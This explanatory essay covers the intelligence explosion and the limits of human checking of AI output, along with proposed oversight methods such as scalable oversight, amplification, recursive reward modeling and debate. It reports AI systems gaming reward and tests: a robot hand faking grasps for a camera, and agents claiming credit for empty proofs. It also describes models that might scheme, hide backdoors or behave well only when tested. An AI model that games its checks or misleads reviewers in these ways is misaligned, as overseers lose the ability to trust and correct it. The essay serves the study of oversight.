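# The intelligence explosion and the limits of human checking of AI output

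## What it means for AI output to outgrow human checking

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI), which would occur if AI systems did the work of improving AI. People less able than these systems would still have to accept or reject the research, code and plans the systems produced, and they might lose the ability to tell good work from bad. A mild form of the problem already exists inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its new code.

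### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking in the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people can. Since people designed the first one, it should be able to improve on its own design. Good concluded that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind."

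Good's argument depends on repeated improvement, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes explicit: a first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Good's premises don't specify how large each gain is or how long each round takes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes the point about present research, where a few generations of improvement would not show that the gains compound. Computing power could limit the pace, since someone has to build the data centers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, answers that better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware, but also reports researcher Paul Christiano's view that gradual acceleration is more likely than a runaway process.

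Good's timing was wrong. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control," a condition that people often omit when they quote him but that appears in a book excerpt on Bookmate. But people need some way to judge whether such advice is sound, and Good did not expect to follow the reasoning of later machines designed by other machines: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

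The mechanism behind the explosion is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work. The "self" can mislead, because no single program has to rewrite its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the "self" as purely structural, meaning a process that feeds back into itself, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through many AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computing hardware together.

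People also disagree about how much human work the term "recursive self-improvement" allows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even where people still do almost everything. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable. Yet the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). The two statements are compatible if Amodei was using the looser sense.

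### Producing, checking and understanding

Suppose an AI system designs a road bridge across an estuary, and a county engineer has to decide whether to build it. The engineer is the judge, meaning the person or weaker AI model that decides whether to accept a stronger system's output. This involves four activities, which people often conflate when they discuss AI oversight.

*Producing* the work means coming up with the drawings and calculations.

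*Checking the result* means finding out whether the design meets its specification, the exact list of what the bridge must do, such as carry forty-ton trucks and survive the worst flood in a century. The engineer could recompute the stresses with separate software, or have the bridge built and park loaded trucks on it.

*Checking the process* means looking at how the system produced the design. A checker would ask whether the system used the real soil samples, whether it ran the simulations it reported, and whether it discarded twenty failures before the success that went into the file.

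*Understanding* the work means being able to explain, without help, why the bridge stands, how the load travels through it and where it would fail.

An engineer can do some kinds of checking without the others. The county can learn something useful from a load test on a bridge that nobody in the office can explain. An engineer who understands the design thoroughly may still miss a wrong digit in the list of bolts. A load test with trucks parked on the bridge on a calm day reveals little about how it would perform in a storm, which is one reason to examine the design process or to have an engineer who knows where the weak points are.

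A real case occurred in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was on the fifth line from the edge, though players learn as children to play that kind of move on the third or fourth. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalled that onlookers thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players later took the idea into their own play. The result vindicated the move before people understood it. Such moves are unusually easy to check in Go because every game ends with a winner within hours, whereas it may take fifty years to find out whether a bridge was well designed.

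Software engineers draw the same distinction. Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. It says the evidence is clear that Claude's code works. It reports that its staff do not fully agree on whether the code is easy for other engineers to understand and build on, though many think it is now about as good as human work.

Understanding also comes in degrees. Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies hold something like a thesis defense, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, without AI assistance. Those people would need to understand the design and what the code does deeply, and know the findings well. They would need only the industry's usual, limited understanding of why the resulting AI model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues also call approval without comprehension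 "meaningless." That seems too strong for the bridge, because a passed load test is evidence no matter who reads it. The claim is easier to defend when no good test of the result exists.

### Three ways checking can fail

The work can be too difficult to check. If the bridge relies on a shape and an alloy that no engineer has used before, the judge may spend a year on the drawings and still not know whether the bridge is safe. Hiring ten more engineers with the same training would not help much.

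AI output can also outgrow human checking through volume alone. Suppose the county receives 4,000 designs a year, each well within its engineers' competence, but has the staff to examine only 40 properly. Its review capacity, the amount of work that the available people can examine properly in a given time, is 40 designs a year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar problem for AI: even if people could settle whether any given action was acceptable, doing so for every action would cost too much. Limited checking probably keeps average behavior in order, but rare failures get through. If 4 of the 4,000 designs are dangerous and the engineers pick their 40 at random, they have about a 4% chance of finding any of the dangerous ones. People also have a motive not to check, since, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) observes, they often automate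 a task precisely so that nobody has to watch it.

AI output can also outgrow human checking by arriving too fast. An engineer can't check even a simple design in time if the review takes three weeks and the contractor pours the concrete tomorrow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) raised this possibility for machines that learn by trial and error, which might act too quickly for a person to judge each move. In a recent experiment, Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference, and one agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing. Some agents copied the trick and others reported it, including one that sent the organizers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, according to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor.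 Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), and the human organizers read the complaints afterwards.

Time pressure harms large decisions as well as small ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the history of the last century runs ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. When technology moves faster, people still think at the same speed, so they have less time for each decision.

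Each failure needs a different remedy. Adding reviewers helps when there is too much output to check, and a mandatory waiting period helps when checks are rushed, but neither helps when reviewers cannot understand the design.

The three need not happen at the same time. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts can't understand. The timing will also differ between fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will accelerate most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. In bridge building, an AI system can redo the stress calculations in seconds, but somebody still has to drill into the riverbed, and concrete still takes weeks to cure. A software company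 could therefore lose track of its own code while a county engineer still keeps up with the work on a bridge.

Even for one bridge, people may lose the ability to do different kinds of checking at different times. The record of how the system reached its design might grow too long for anyone to read while the calculations remain easy to follow, and a load test would still work after the engineer could no longer follow either. So there may never be a single point at which human checking ends. Good's definition obscures this because it starts with a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual task.

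### Training from human feedback

Human judgment also enters earlier, during training, where its mistakes do a different kind of damage. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach machines tasks that people can recognize when done well but cannot demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot.

Their method ran in a loop. The robot moved about, at first at random. A person watched two clips of its behavior, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second program, the reward predictor, learned from these choices to give each clip a score that matched what the person would prefer. The robot then adjusted its behavior to raise its predicted score, which produced new clips for the person to compare. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, the predictor puts the chance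 that the person prefers the first at

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option about a 73% chance. After each batch of comparisons, the researchers adjusted the predictor so that its percentages fitted people's actual choices as closely as possible. The method was attractive because it needed little human effort. People judged less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its surroundings, and teaching the backflip took about an hour of their time. Developers have since used the same approach to steer large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

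When people rate a system's output, its score depends on what they prefer, and they can judge only what they can see. Dharna and colleagues recount a case in which researchers trained a robot hand to grasp objects while people judged it through one camera. The hand learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. Because someone noticed the trick, the team was able to fix the problem by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth.

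The robot need not have meant to deceive anyone. Training strengthens whatever behavior wins approval, and from that camera angle a fake grasp won as much approval as a real one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that raters answered at random 10% of the time. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a misleading camera angle fools everyone in the same direction, so the predictor learns the error as though it were a preference.

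If the county engineer were the rater, comparing pairs of bridge designs for an hour a day, sound designs would often win. So would designs with clear drawings, confidently stated safety margins and a reassuring summary. Training could separate the two only through the engineer's ability to tell them apart. As the designs got harder to judge, that ability would affect the ratings less and presentation would affect them more.

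### Two definitions of scalable oversight

Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors at the task in hand. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term in an earlier sense, for the problem of supervising a system whose work takes too long to evaluate properly every time. Their example was an office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every practice run. They instead use signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that learns from those may sweep the mess under the rug. One proposal was to let the robot see its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, and have it learn which of the quick signals predict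 that reward.

Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. A careful inspection would have settled whether the office in the 2016 example was clean, but it might not settle whether the work of such a system is correct, because the inspector lacks knowledge that the system has or the system is deliberately misleading the inspector. The supervisor's limited time is therefore no longer the main problem.

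In the bridge example, Amodei and colleagues' definition describes a failure of volume, where the engineer can judge any one design but not all of them. Bowman and colleagues describe a failure of difficulty, since their engineer might fail on the first design. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both as sources of the problem. A method that solves one may not solve the other. For example, an automatic reviewer that copies the engineer's judgment would clear the backlog of 4,000 designs, but it would repeat the engineer's mistakes on every design too hard for the engineer.

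Bodkin and colleagues know of no work on helping people keep up with large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research. Amodei and colleagues posed a different problem in 2016, which was how to train a machine well with a small amount of human attention.

### Where the views divide

Almost everyone who writes about the subject accepts that unaided people will not be able to examine everything AI systems produce. They disagree about what follows from this, and much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact.

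Humans might keep control of AI that is far more capable than they are if engineers with AI assistants can reliably catch the flaws in designs they could not have produced themselves, but not if the assistants mostly make the engineers more confident.

If AI output outgrows human review over decades, there is time to train reviewers, build better tests and rewrite regulations, such as those for bridges. People may have to choose between accepting work unexamined and slowing it down if the change happens within a couple of years.

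Any rule that work must stop when people no longer understand it depends on someone admitting that they don't understand. An engineer who can no longer follow a design has reasons to sign it anyway when the contractor is waiting and a neighboring county is already building.

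## Whether judging work is easier than doing it

People who hope to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves usually start from the everyday observation that recognizing good work takes less time and skill than producing it. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 work on training from human preferences, based a research plan on this idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), written while he was at OpenAI. AI systems would do most of the research on making AI safe, and people would evaluate it. Critics reply that the observation comes from tasks with convenient tests, and that much of the research Leike wants to hand over has no such tests.

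### Why checking an answer can be cheap

Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. The obvious method is to divide 8,633 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime number in turn. The first 23 primes fail. The 24th, 89, works, and the other factor is 97. Anyone who has the answer can confirm it with a single multiplication.

The difference in work between checking factors and finding them grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while trial division can take about 10ⁿ attempts. Doubling the number of digits therefore quadruples the work of checking and squares the work of searching. Faster factoring methods exist, but they are still too slow for very large numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit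 primes. A computer can confirm the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difficulty.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, makes the idea general. The class called P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps limited by some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class called NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution within such a limit. Everything in P is also in NP, because a computer can check an answer by solving the problem again. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems that no fast method can solve, and Leike cites this as formal support for his principle. (Factoring might turn out to be easy even if they are right.)

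Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more familiar examples, such as sudoku and crosswords. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly check whether the site is working. A quick check can show whether the photographs load, but finding out whether the site leaks passwords takes longer.

Leike adds sports, where spectators who could never play professionally can tell who is winning, and smartphones, which are far easier to compare than to build. He also cites employers, who spend much less effort evaluating employees than the employees spend working. If those evaluations carried no information, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that stopped doing them should outperform the rest.

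His evidence from academic peer review is the most relevant, since he wants to automate research. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. In an experiment at the conference, reviewing committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper and 94% of the time on which papers deserved a prominent slot.

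These figures are less impressive than they look. If each committee accepted one paper in four, two committees choosing at random would still agree on 62.5% of papers, because both would reject most of them. If each gave a prominent slot to 3 papers in 100, random choice would produce about 94% agreement. Two committees can also agree because they share a mistaken idea of what good research looks like. Even so, 77% agreement would be better than chance if committees accepted one paper in four, and the reviewers reached it with about 1% of the authors' effort.

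### Where the rule breaks down

Leike himself lists exceptions to the claim that judging work is easier than doing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but recognizing that the encrypted file contains a dog is very hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test a pill without expensive laboratory equipment, so the market is full of products that lack the ingredients or benefits they advertise.

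Complexity theory also gives only narrow support to the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it can't show that solutions are usually quick to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than doing. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. A buyer can get around this by accepting only programs simple enough to follow, but this means rejecting all the good work that is too complicated, which may be most of what a stronger system has to offer.

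A more ordinary difficulty is that flaws in a long-term plan can take decades to show. Suppose a county asks an AI system for a fifty-year flood strategy, and in an afternoon the system drafts a plan for levees that should withstand the sort of flood expected once a century. The plan relies on a soil survey that understates how fast the riverbank erodes, and the levees would give way in such a flood. The chance of one is 1% each year, so the chance of avoiding one is about 90% over the first ten years (0.99¹⁰) and about 61% over all fifty. For the first decade the bad plan will probably have the same record as a good one, and families will have built houses behind the levees because of that record. An expert who redid the soil survey would catch the mistake early, but would first have to suspect the survey rather than one of the plan's hundred other assumptions.

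In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), AI safety researcher John Wentworth says he thinks people overrate their ability to judge even the things they buy. He believes that if he researched his keyboard, water bottle, carpet or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects people who delegate safety research to AI to get similarly flawed work, because they don't know what to look for. A reader, who like Wentworth was relying on personal impressions, replied that when they learned more about popular products, they mostly discovered clever features they had missed.

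A comment under the same essay describes a case where a judge learns little even from a failure. A company runs an expensive, one-off project that needs all 100 workers to do their parts correctly, and it fails. If each worker had a 1% chance of making a mistake, the chance that all 100 got it right was 37%. Learning that the project failed raises the chance that any given worker made a mistake from 1% to 1.6%. The company would need another expensive investigation to find out who was at fault.

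Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, thinks these difficulties are worst for plans to control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. In most fields, he says, checking is easy because people can try something and see if it works, or because they know what makes an answer good. Neither is true of a plan to control a superintelligence. Trying the plan could be fatal, and a trial on a smaller system is informative only if the larger one will behave the same way, which is what people would need to know. Yudkowsky compares this to giving all your money to someone who has shown you a toy version of an investment strategy. He has also argued that no plan simple enough for people to check would be powerful enough to save the world.

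Yudkowsky also expects that if people reward a system for good proposals, it will learn what persuades them. A reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's essays, similarly objects that selecting strategies that look promising to a reviewer also selects ones that fool the reviewer.

Selection can defeat a fairly good judge. Suppose a reviewer passes 95% of sound proposals and mistakenly passes 5% of unsound ones. If half of the proposals are sound, then 95% of those that pass are sound. If only one proposal in a hundred is sound, the figure drops to 16%. If a system submits 100 unsound proposals, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. Training involves many thousands of attempts, so a system could find the reviewer's blind spots by chance, as the robot hand did with its camera.

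Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, worries that people may lack the concepts they need to judge an AI's work. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compares people overseeing vastly superhuman AI to first graders supervising people with multiple doctorates. He imagines a system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, and a human rater who can't tell whether the code contains a security backdoor. An AI assistant might help by flagging line 394,894 as suspicious, since a person can check one line. Aschenbrenner is less hopeful about cases where the system has, in effect, discovered quantum physics and the judge knows only Newtonian physics.

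### How much stronger than the judge a system can be

Leike and his critics are partly making different comparisons. Leike's principle is that a person or an AI system can judge work that is better than they could produce. Aschenbrenner's example is first graders supervising people far more capable than they are. Aschenbrenner accepts the principle, which he says gets people "some of the way 'for free,'" but he doubts that it can make up for a large difference in ability. He points out that GPT-2 and even GPT-3 could not reliably have caught GPT-4 misbehaving.

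Wentworth's refrigerator example illustrates a related confusion. A buyer who can't see what is wrong with a refrigerator would have even more trouble building a better one. Judging is therefore still easier than making, but not easy enough to get the buyer a good refrigerator.

Leike's view is strongest when an easy test covers everything the judge cares about, as when multiplying proposed factors shows whether they are right. It can also hold without such a test if mistakes are discovered soon and do limited damage. For example, a phone with a bad battery gets bad reviews within months, and the next model can be better. The critics' view is stronger when a flaw can stay hidden until it is too late to fix, or when a system has searched through many options for one that the judge will approve. The acceptable error rate also depends on the stakes. Catching nine bad papers out of ten would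 be an excellent result for a conference's reviewers, but letting through one in ten plans that would kill everyone is unacceptable.

Leike concedes much of this. He warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, someone can plant a hidden flaw in an AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know that trick will miss it. He also leaves open whether code is easier to check than to write if the reviewer doesn't dare run it. Rewriting the code from scratch may sometimes be easier, he says, but reviewers can do that only while they are still able to write such code themselves.

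### Handing alignment research to AI

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In an intelligence explosion, alignment research done at human speed would fall behind, so Leike wants to automate it too. In 2022 he set a modest goal of building a system that could make more progress on alignment than people could. That system would then help with the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. The system wouldn't need internet access or goals of its own, and people could discard any of its work that they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

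Leike argues that people can judge this research. If they couldn't, human alignment research would face the same problem, because a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. Every AI developer would have to find the solution independently.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith argues that that argument doesn't fully apply to AI, because people judge their colleagues' research partly by what they know about the colleagues, who are mostly trying to do good work. They may have much less evidence that an AI system is trying to do good work. Carlsmith also points out that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a developer who wants AI to match the best human researchers must first decide which experts' judgments to rely on.

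Carlsmith, a philosopher, focuses first on AI systems that are as good as top human experts and are not secretly trying to gain power, which he calls scheming. Even these systems could fail people who can't evaluate their work. They might cheat on tests or tell researchers what they want to hear. People might also have no idea how to judge a piece of research.

Someone judging research can check the result or the process that produced it. Carlsmith argues that checking an AI's process largely means predicting how a system that behaves well on work people can check will behave on work they can't. To make that prediction, researchers could run experiments on the system's behavior or examine its internal workings. Evidence about the process matters more as the outputs get harder to judge, but a scheming system could make it misleading by behaving well whenever it suspected a test.

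Some kinds of research are easier to judge than others. Carlsmith calls some of it "number go up" work, because people can tell from a single measurement whether it succeeded. For example, AI companies can measure whether a model has become better at predicting internet text, and safety researchers can measure whether it cheats less often on a set of tests.

A recent experiment suggests that AI can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the bad behavior and largely preserved the models' general abilities. The researchers chose these behaviors because public benchmarks for them already existed, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether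 automation is speeding up progress toward aligned AI.

Most scientists have to judge whether an experiment was well designed, what the results mean and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of settling such questions, because they can run further experiments and, in some fields, check the mathematics. Progress is slower where experiments are difficult. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, and economists often can't run controlled trials. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is like ordinary experimental science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it. Companies will also have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate AI's scientific work in other fields, although they might not learn in time.

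Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. This includes philosophy, long-range forecasting and some parts of alignment research, such as working out which dangers to expect from systems that don't exist yet, or deciding whether a company's overall safety plan makes sense. People have disagreed about philosophical questions for centuries, which suggests that they are not very good at recognizing correct answers. He notes that today's AI systems are decent at philosophy and that automating it might be easy, since nobody has to wait for experiments. But developers would still struggle to know whether they had succeeded.

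Carlsmith proposes automating experimental work first. Vast numbers of AI researchers could then test ways of supervising AI, study how models behave and examine how they work inside, all of which would help people decide when to trust AI on conceptual questions. He is cautiously optimistic that people can develop a trustworthy automated researcher without any major conceptual advance. But he accepts that someone will have to combine the experimental results to judge whether that researcher is safe, and that this is partly conceptual work.

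The past year gives some support to both halves of his analysis. Leike, now at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) that Claude writes almost all of the alignment team's research code and does most of the transcript reading. He also describes a test in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By that measure, which he calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models improved a lot during 2025. But although the company's research on supervising stronger AI focused for much of the year on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, the company made little progress on them, and he didn't know why. In April 2026, Leike wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate.

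Leike thinks alignment researchers will be able to follow the alignment work of an AI system at their own level, because it is in their area of expertise. This assumes that AI will stay near that level for a while. Aschenbrenner expects AI abilities to be uneven. By the time a system matches human researchers in its weakest areas, he thinks, it will be far better than they are in others, such as coding and mathematics. If he is right, people may have to judge partly superhuman research from the start. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike as saying that the field is still working "on easy mode," since people can still supervise today's models. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agrees that the crucial test is yet to come.

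Jacob Pfau raises another problem in a response to Leike's 2026 essay (he copied the response into the discussion of *Scalable oversight at Resolution*). Human science corrects its mistakes partly because different groups make different ones. If copies of one AI model, or several similar models, did most of the research, they would tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, it could be as high as 20%. This weakens Leike's suggestion to have the models replicate their most interesting findings many times.

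Pfau adds that researchers can't confine judgment calls to a few tasks that people then check. An AI system that writes a large program has to decide what to plot, which patterns to mention and how to organize the code. To check every such decision, a reviewer would have to go through nearly all the work.

### Getting an AI system to report what it knows

Judging an AI system's work would be much easier if people could ask the system whether the work had any flaws and rely on the answer. Making this possible is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to tell people everything it knows, even when they know too little to supervise its answers.

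Leike describes a hypothetical system that is excellent at predicting biological processes but bad at explaining them. The system designs a new drug. Clinical trials won't reveal side effects that take a very long time to appear, but the system may have predicted them, so people would like to ask it whether the drug is safe.

Suppose its developers train it to answer such questions using 1,000 older drugs, and reward it when its answer matches the verdict of a panel of doctors. It could learn to report either its own prediction of what each drug does or what the doctors would believe. Whenever the doctors are right, an accurate system gives the same answer either way, so the developers can't tell from the rewards which habit it has learned.

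Mistakes by the doctors make things worse. If they misjudge 20 of the drugs, a system that accurately reports its own predictions scores 980, while one that reports what the doctors would believe scores 1,000, so training favors the second. If the developers threw out every question the doctors might have got wrong, the two systems would tie. But if a new drug were later dangerous in a way the doctors couldn't detect, the first system would warn them and the second would tell them the drug was safe.

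So the outcome depends on what is natural for the model to learn. Aschenbrenner is hopeful. He argues that a superhuman model that breaks the law should know it is doing so, and that lawbreaking is probably a natural enough concept that even weak supervision could get the model to report it. He is more doubtful that researchers could settle the matter just by looking inside the model, because they might find many internal features that seem to represent the truth. One might represent what the model knows, while others might represent what a particular person would think or what the raters want to hear.

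In 2022, Leike argued that people should insist on evidence. Suppose an AI system writes a program that works only if a certain number is prime, and the system can reliably guess that it is. If it can't show why, people should reject the program, whether the guess is honest or part of a trick. They would lose some good work this way, and might have to use a slower program or do the job themselves. Leike thought this loss might be acceptable in alignment research. It would be harder to accept in a competitive industry, where another company might use the program anyway.

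He also thought the problem might be less serious in practice than in theory. OpenAI had compared how well its models could recognize a flawed answer with how well they could point out the flaw. A large gap would have suggested that the models were detecting problems they didn't report. The gap was surprisingly small, although it didn't shrink as the models got larger. This is mildly encouraging, but training a model to recognize flawed answers takes examples that people have labeled, so the comparison provides little evidence about work that is too hard for people to label correctly.

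### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review

Outside experts already review AI companies' claims that their systems are safe. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument with access to some unpublished material. In May it concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim. That finding leaves open how large the risk was.

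In its next risk report, a 186-page document published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." Yet even Anthropic, which had built the models, noted that the same evidence could still plausibly support "very low."

People can still read what these models write, but misalignment is hard to test for. Testers can find out relatively easily whether a model can do something dangerous by setting it the task and seeing whether it succeeds, at least if the model isn't hiding its abilities. To find out whether it is misaligned, they have to predict how it would behave in situations that haven't arisen, including ones where it believed nobody was watching.

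## How AI could help people check stronger AI

People who can't judge a piece of work by themselves might be able to do so with help from other AI systems. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the main methods for this in 2018, and theorists have since worked out conditions under which some of them succeed or fail. A later method, weak-to-strong training, relies on the stronger model to do better than the person or weaker model that teaches it, without giving that teacher any help.

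### Splitting a question into parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a method for training AI on tasks such as comparing two designs for a public transit system. A planner's opinion of the designs may be poor, and it takes about ten years to find out how well a real system works. Iterated amplification builds a better opinion from the answers to easier questions.

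To decide which design is better, the planner asks an AI model smaller questions, such as which design would serve riders better, which would cost less, and what could go wrong with each. The planner weighs the answers and writes a verdict. The model then trains on the original question and the verdict, so that next time it can reach a similar verdict in one step. The planner uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

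At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the planner can work out alone. Once it has learned to answer simple questions, the planner can break slightly harder ones into simple parts. A planner with several copies of the model should always do a little better than one copy, and training keeps moving the model toward that level. The subquestions can be split too. For example, a comparison of costs can be split into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. If every question splits into three, ten levels of splitting produce 59,049 small questions. Nobody has to ask them all, because the model has already learned to answer the questions one level down.

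The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of the model well enough to beat a single copy. The improvement can be small. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. But the planner has to split the question sensibly and combine the answers, which involves value judgments, such as how much disruption a faster bus route is worth. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program split up puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split up real problems.

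Mistakes can also build up. If a verdict depends on 20 answers and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 18%. The planner may notice some of these mistakes because they conflict with other answers. A mistake that every copy makes is harder to notice. If the model overestimates how many people will take the bus, its answers about usefulness, revenue and crowding will all be wrong but consistent with one another. The planner may take this agreement as confirmation, and the next round of training will then reinforce the mistake.

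### Training assistants to help with evaluation

Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed a closely related method, recursive reward modeling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Researchers had used ordinary reward modeling to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from people's ratings. In the recursive version, the raters get help from AI assistants that people have trained in the same way on easier tasks.

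Leike and colleagues give the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Someone would have to read every draft in full to rate it, which is slow and expensive. So people first train assistants to do smaller jobs, such as summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. People can judge this work directly, and the assistants' reports then help them rate whole novels much faster. In general, each system helps people evaluate the next, more capable one, and the human share of the work shrinks at every level. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them.

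Together, the assistants need to check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether a plot is original, the writing system isn't rewarded for originality and might copy a published novel if that earns a high rating. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI system propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. That would work less well if both systems had learned from the same data and tended to overlook the same things.

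The method also needs each evaluation task to be simpler than the task it helps to evaluate, and mistakes not to grow from one level to the next. If each level preserves 95% of what people care about, only about 60% is left after ten levels. Errors could instead shrink if assistants looked for mistakes made at the level below. Leike and colleagues describe whether errors grow or shrink as an important open question. If someone could show that errors stay within a limit, they could argue by induction that the whole chain is safe, by showing that the first level is safe and that whenever one level is safe, the next is too.

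### Two models arguing before a judge

With amplification, a person has to think of the right subquestions. Debate gives that job to an opponent.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AI models. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. A win for one is a loss for the other. The two can be copies of the same model, which gets better at finding flaws in arguments by playing against itself many times. After training, nobody needs to hold the debates, because the model should have learned to start with an answer that would survive one.

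Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A complete comparison would have to cover weather, beaches, flights and prices. The debate instead follows a single line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can settle, and a model that abandons its line of argument loses.

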